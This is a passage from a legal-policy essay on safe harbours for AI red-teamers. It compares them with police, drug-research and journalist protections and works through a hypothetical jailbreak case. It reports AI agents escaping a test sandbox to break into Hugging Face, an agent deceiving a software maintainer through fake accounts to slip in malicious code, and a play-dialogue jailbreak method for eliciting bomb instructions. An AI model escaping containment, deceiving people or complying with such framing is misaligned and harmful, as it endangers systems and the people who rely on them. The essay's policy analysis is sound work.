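A simpler rule would make compensation a condition of the safe harbour. The laboratory would pay the florist even if she could not prove fault, and in return it could not be prosecuted if it had been careful. A large developer could easily afford this. A university might need insurance or a public fund, much as the Australian government pays successful civil claims over authorised undercover work.

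Rare accidents with many victims are the difficult case. If the maintainer in AISI's case had accepted the malicious code, the code could have reached everyone who installed the project's software. An insurer might refuse to cover such a loss or charge more than a small laboratory could pay. A government that wants independent testing could cover losses above a fixed amount, at least for tests it has approved beforehand. A small laboratory that can get neither insurance nor public backing probably should not run the riskiest tests.

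### Telling the people affected

Compensation is not much use to people who don't know what happened to them. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Belgium gives volunteers 24 hours to report a flaw they find in someone else's system. It would be odd to give a company with hundreds of agents longer than that to report an attack by one of them.

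The deadline should start when a careful tester would have noticed the attack, as Belgium's does for researchers. If it started only when the tester actually noticed, it would reward poor monitoring. OpenAI, for example, took a week to find out about the attack on Hugging Face.

The duty should also be wider than Canada's, which requires notice to people whose property an undercover officer destroys but not to people the officer only deceives. The maintainer in AISI's case lost no property but had been arguing with people who did not exist. Someone in that position may need to check what else they accepted from the same accounts.

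Testers might object that a prompt, honest notice would give prosecutors a confession. A legislature could bar prosecutors from using the notice as evidence against the tester but still let the florist use it to claim her $3,000.

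## What the police and tester cases share, and where they differ

| Case | Who is covered? | For what purpose? | Which laws does it lift? | What stays forbidden? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police drivers (Britain, New York) | People driving for the police | Police work that traffic rules would hinder; emergencies | Listed traffic rules | Careless driving (Britain); recklessness (New York) | Courts, afterwards |
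| Undercover work (Canada, Australia, UK) | Officers and civilians who work with them | Mostly investigating crime | Most offences | Killing, serious injury, sexual offences; no list in the UK | Senior officials, then outside bodies |
| Qualified immunity | US officials | Official duties | None; it blocks damages | Violating clearly established rights | A judge, afterwards |
| Supremacy Clause immunity | US federal officers | Federal duties | State criminal law | Acts beyond what seemed necessary | A judge, before trial |
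| Police hacking (US, UK) | Police; US intelligence agencies | Mostly investigation | Anti-hacking laws | Hacking without separate authority | Usually a judge, beforehand |
| US hacking programme of August 2026 | Vetted companies | Disrupting foreign criminals | None by itself | Anything outside the written approval | The departments that run it |
| Justice Department policy | Security researchers | Finding or fixing security flaws | None; prosecutors decline hacking charges | Extortion, avoidable harm | The department |
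| Company safe harbours | Anyone who follows the rules | Finding flaws | The company's own claims | Needless damage, taking sensitive data | The company, then a court |
| EU code | Evaluators whom a company selects | Assessing systemic risks | The company's own claims | Disruption, misuse of data | The company; the AI Office |
| UK testing defence | People whom a minister authorises | Testing for illegal sexual material | Listed offences | All other offences | The minister, beforehand |
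| Belgian and Portuguese laws | Anyone; in Portugal, only without extra gain | Finding and reporting flaws | Listed computer offences | Disproportionate steps, late reports | Prosecutors and courts |
| Latvian draft; British plan | Anyone; accredited nationals | Finding flaws | None expressly; basic unauthorised access | Endangering systems; going beyond a scan | Courts |

All of these arrangements specify a purpose and still forbid some harmful conduct. The main difference is that most of the police rules remove criminal liability, whereas testers mostly have promises from companies not to sue and from federal prosecutors not to charge. Belgium and Portugal have gone further by protecting testers in law, and Britain will too once its testing defence takes effect. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) still lists that defence as in progress.

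Whether the check comes before or after the act depends roughly on how dangerous the act is and how long people have to plan it. An officer cannot ask a judge before driving through a red light, but she can usually wait for a warrant before hacking a laptop. The rules for testers are much the same. Britain requires a minister's approval before a test that may produce CSAM, while Belgium lets a volunteer find a flaw in a shop's website first and report it within a day.

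The police rules are therefore useful models for drafting a safe harbour for testers. Whether testers deserve one depends on whether the reasons for exempting police also apply to them, and few writers have considered this. Longpre and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with security research and research on social media, and Stanford HAI draws the same parallels.

CyberUp Campaign and techUK's *Time for reform?* (2020) makes the closest comparison with covert police work, though it is about security researchers rather than AI testers. In the foreword, Ruth Edwards, then a member of Parliament, cited the bill that became Britain's law on crimes by covert sources as a sign that lawmakers increasingly accept defences for people who break the law while doing the right thing. She gave the comparison one sentence and did not discuss how researchers differ from covert sources.

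### Public office and the duty to act

A public office makes it clear who holds a power and who is responsible for its misuse. A police officer's employer can take the power away and usually pays compensation if the officer injures someone, but an independent tester may have no employer.

In English law, holding an office can make a defence easier to prove, even when the defence is open to others. Under section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978, most people using the defence have to prove that making an indecent image was necessary for fighting crime. Ofcom's staff, and people who assist it with online safety, have to prove only that they made the image for that work.

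An engineer who generates an illegal image to test an app's filter has a defence if she is assisting Ofcom with an inquiry into the app. If she runs the same test on her own initiative, she has to persuade a court that it was necessary. She holds no public office in either case, but when she assists Ofcom, her protection comes from Ofcom's official role. Informants who commit crimes for the police are protected in a similar way.

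A power tied to an office can also go to people who cannot use it. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, points out that law enforcement agencies are allowed to assess whether models produce such material but may lack the budget or technical expertise to do so. AI developers, who presumably have both, cannot directly assess their models for this.

A better reason for treating police differently is that they often have to act. If a dispatcher sends an officer to a stabbing, it would be unfair to prosecute her for speeding on the way. Nobody orders a hobbyist to jailbreak a chatbot, and if the law worries her, she can stop.

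*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teamers with military red teams, hackers whom companies hire to find flaws, and the Devil's Advocate, the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. All of them were given the job of finding fault. The staff of a government AI institute have that job too, so the argument from fairness also applies to them. For uninvited outsiders, the argument is instead that the public loses useful tests if legal risk deters them.

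The evidence for that loss is thin, even in ordinary security research. In a survey by the CyberUp Campaign and techUK, 58% of researchers said the Computer Misuse Act had been a barrier to their own or their colleagues' research, and 23% believed it had stopped them from preventing harm to businesses or citizens. But the survey had only 46 respondents, and the campaign recruited them partly through its own mailing lists.

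### Training and discipline

Police forces train their drivers and undercover officers and can discipline them without a criminal trial. AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). The paper recommends borrowing from cyber red-teaming, where the testers and the organisation they attack follow rules of engagement. These rules can set the methods, the limits, the timetable for disclosure and the testers' legal protection.

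This would suit contractors well. An uninvited tester has nobody to negotiate with, so she needs rules that the developer or the state has published for everyone.

An employer can discipline staff lightly for a small breach, for example by giving a constable a warning for filing a report late. But a volunteer in Belgium who reports a flaw late can lose her whole defence.

A professional register could provide a milder sanction, such as a six-month suspension. But suspension deters only people who need to be on the register, so it would have little effect on hobbyists unless the law made registration a condition of protection.

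### The developer's interest in the result

A police superior who approves an undercover drug purchase usually wants it to produce evidence, because she has interests of her own, such as securing a conviction. A developer who approves a test of its own model may prefer that the test find nothing, or at least nothing that becomes public. Police superiors are therefore more likely to approve too many operations, and developers to approve too few tests.

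This affects what kind of oversight each group needs. Oversight of covert policing exists largely to catch overly generous approvals. AI testers also need someone who can overrule a refusal to approve their testing.

Longpre and colleagues note that letting companies select their own auditors creates well-known conflicts of interest. They quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups, who argued that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that laboratories with direct connections to AI companies do much of the research on those companies' models. Less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to risk doing such research.

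Some protections would let developers test their own models, including Britain's testing defence and Riana Pfefferkorn's proposal for Congress. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, in Tech Policy Press, describes Pfefferkorn's proposal.

These protections remove a good excuse for not testing, but a company could still run an easy test and advertise the result. Police forces have a similar conflict of interest when they investigate their own officers, so England and Wales have an independent body for serious complaints. An AI regulator could provide a similar check by repeating a sample of the company's tests.

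### Victims who cannot complain

A pedestrian hit by a patrol car knows what happened and can complain or sue. People deceived by an undercover officer may never find out, so inspectors have to look for abuses themselves. Many AI tests need similar inspection because any harm may be spread among people who cannot trace it to the test.

Suppose a tester publishes a prompt that gets a chatbot to write convincing fake messages from a bank, and strangers use it to defraud 200 pensioners. The pensioners don't know the prompt exists, so they can't complain about the tester. A safe harbour that relied on complaints would miss this case. Logs, reporting deadlines and occasional inspections would work better, along with a rule against publishing a working prompt before the developer has had time to respond.

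The people who suffer when nobody runs a test are just as hard to identify. If the law had deterred the tester from looking for the flaw, a criminal might have found the prompt and defrauded the same pensioners, who would have had no reason to blame the law.

The incidents of summer 2026 were more like a police car crash, because Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems. A right to compensation is more useful to a victim who knows about the harm than it would be to the pensioners.

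### Licensed research with drugs and pathogens

American drug law protects both police and researchers, so it allows a fairly direct comparison. Officers lawfully enforcing drug laws generally face no civil or criminal liability under the Controlled Substances Act, according to OpenJurist. They also do not have to register before handling drugs as part of their duties (Casemine, 2016).

Researchers do have to register. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may then exempt a researcher from prosecution for federal, state and local drug offences, but only for acts within the scope of her registration (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). To apply, she must explain how she will protect society's interests and state that the project needs the exemption to succeed (FindLaw). Her protection therefore depends on an official approving her work, whereas police are protected because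 of their duties.

AI testers are closer to the drug researchers than to police. Like the researchers, they are mostly private individuals who choose the work, and an agency that does not sell the product could approve their work. The exemption for drug researchers also covers state charges, which the Justice Department's policy on hacking does not. Registration would also help distinguish real testers from impostors.

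A licence makes most sense where the material is illegal to hold. Anyone can open a chatbot and type a question, so it would be odd to require a licence for certain questions. An agency whose main job is enforcement, such as the DEA, might also be too cautious about approving research.

The rules on dangerous pathogens put more requirements on the place where the work happens. American laboratories must register to hold the most dangerous pathogens, the government screens the people who have access, and the laboratory must report any release. This is a good model for testing AI agents that can attack computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment run by a well-known company with the right to test them, so checking the tester's identity would not have prevented the attack, but inspecting the environment might have.

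### Journalists and social media researchers

Journalism, unlike the drug precedent, explains why a tester should be free to work without anyone's approval. A newspaper would be much less useful to its readers if it needed permission from a company, or a licence from the government, before investigating that company. A tester who suspects that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would also be much less useful if they needed permission or a licence to investigate.

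The Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a British law reform group, has proposed a public-interest defence to hacking charges for security professionals, journalists and academics, according to ITPro's *Computer Misuse Act 'putting critical UK infrastructure at risk'*. The defence would apply even if the system's owner objected.

Social media researchers are an even closer match. Platforms control these researchers' access, prohibit some of their methods and may be embarrassed by their findings. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposed a safe harbour for these researchers. Klyman and colleagues think its wording would probably have excluded the main AI platforms, and they asked Congress to cover AI research too. Several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

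A promise not to sue may help AI testers less than it helps social media researchers. Researchers who lose their social network accounts can often still read public posts, but testers who lose their chatbot accounts usually can't keep studying the model, because its answers are not public.

The journalism precedent also offers weak support for dangerous tests. The US First Amendment protects what a reporter publishes much more than how she gets the story, and it does not allow her to break into an office. Research into which posts a platform recommends rarely produces anything dangerous in itself, whereas a successful jailbreak may produce instructions for a weapon.

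Licensing therefore suits tests that are dangerous in themselves, and the freedom that journalists have suits tests whose main risk is embarrassing the developer.

### Would compulsory audits create an office?

An auditor is closer to an officeholder than a volunteer is, because the law requires someone to do the job and the developer cannot simply refuse. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A New York bill would require large developers to hire outside verifiers with access to unredacted documents, and the state would accredit the verifiers from 2029. The Massachusetts Senate's version of another bill calls for an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

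Such laws would give some testers a duty to act and, in New York, a recognised qualification. They would do less to address conflicts of interest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Klyman and colleagues' proposal, published another in September 2026 for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally.

However, the auditor might not do any red-teaming, since she could check that a developer has followed its own safety framework without sending a jailbreak prompt. A duty to examine a system also does not by itself override criminal law, so an auditor whose tests might produce CSAM would still need an exemption.

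Disclose.io reviewed ten state bills, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten gives volunteers a safe harbour or makes researchers liable for anything.

Disclose.io is more worried that the bills could indirectly lead developers to block security researchers' requests. Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, and developers often cannot tell an attacker's request from a researcher's, so they may block both. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were already blocking such requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, for example, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff switched to a model they could run themselves.

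Connecticut's law partly avoids this problem because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which leaves out authorised tests. Disclose.io wants other states to copy the definition and to state in each law that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. This would help a consultant who uses a chatbot to check a client's network, but it would do little for someone who tests the chatbot itself without permission.

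New York's law exempts accredited colleges that do academic AI research from developers' duties, but it doesn't exempt independent researchers. If legislators keep adding privileges for institutions, developers may find it easier to dismiss a volunteer's report by saying that testing is the auditors' job. Audits every year, or even every 120 days, would also miss flaws that appear between them, when millions of people are using the product.

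### One jailbreak under the different regimes

Suppose a chemistry teacher in Ohio, who has no connection to any AI company, gets a company's chatbot to explain how to build a bomb by asking for the explanation as dialogue in a play. The company's software closes her account that evening. The next day she signs up with another email address and repeats the prompt ten times to see how often it works. She then sends the prompt to the company and shows it to nobody else.

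| Regime | Jailbreak | Second account | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Protected from federal hacking charges | Protected, unless she had received a personal warning | Useful evidence of good faith |
| HackerOne's safe harbour, if the company has adopted it | Protected from the company's claims | Probably protected from a lawsuit, but not from another ban | Required |
| 2024 safe harbour proposal | Protected | Uncertain; she could appeal against the ban instead | Required promptly |
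| EU code | Protected only if the company had selected her | The same | The same |
| UK testing defence | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Belgian law, if the chatbot ran in Belgium | Possibly protected | Possibly protected, if necessary to verify the flaw | Required within 24 hours |

The teacher broke the company's terms, but under current US law her jailbreak is probably not a hacking offence, and copyright law is unlikely to be a problem because she broke no technical locks.

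American federal law punishes people who share bomb instructions intending, or knowing, that someone will use them for violence, so it does not apply to a confidential report to the developer. In Britain, merely keeping the instructions could be a terrorism offence, which the testing defence does not cover.

The tester's use of a second account is the weakest part of her case, though she can argue that the software closed one account without banning her personally. If she had been warned personally, she would have to rely on the Justice Department's protection for security research, which may not cover jailbreaks. HackerOne's broader definition of good-faith research would suit her better.

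Some rules copied from the police would protect her better than others. A list like New York's could include jailbreak prompts and second accounts, and it would protect her as long as she was not reckless. Sending one prompt ten times and reporting it privately seems far from reckless. A scheme like Canada's would let her use both on her own judgment, but only if an official had already designated her, and a teacher who tries a prompt one evening is unlikely to have applied. She would also need to apply in advance for a licence like the drug researchers', though it would protect her from Ohio's prosecutors as well as federal ones.

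A rule like qualified immunity would probably block a claim for damages against the tester, since no court seems to have ruled on a case like hers. But this would help her little, because the company has hardly any losses to claim. The exemption for police hacking would not help her at all, because she has no warrant and is not investigating a crime.

She might also want to publish an article about the flaw once the company has fixed it. The protection for journalists would be most useful here. In a study of researchers' legal worries that Lawfare describes, participants mentioned defamation as well as hacking and copyright law. Her article could explain the flaw without printing the prompt, and her log of the ten attempts would help her show that the article was true.

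But she may not be able to find out whether the company has fixed the flaw. Of the regimes that would cover an uninvited tester like her, only the 2024 proposal would give her a way to get her account back.
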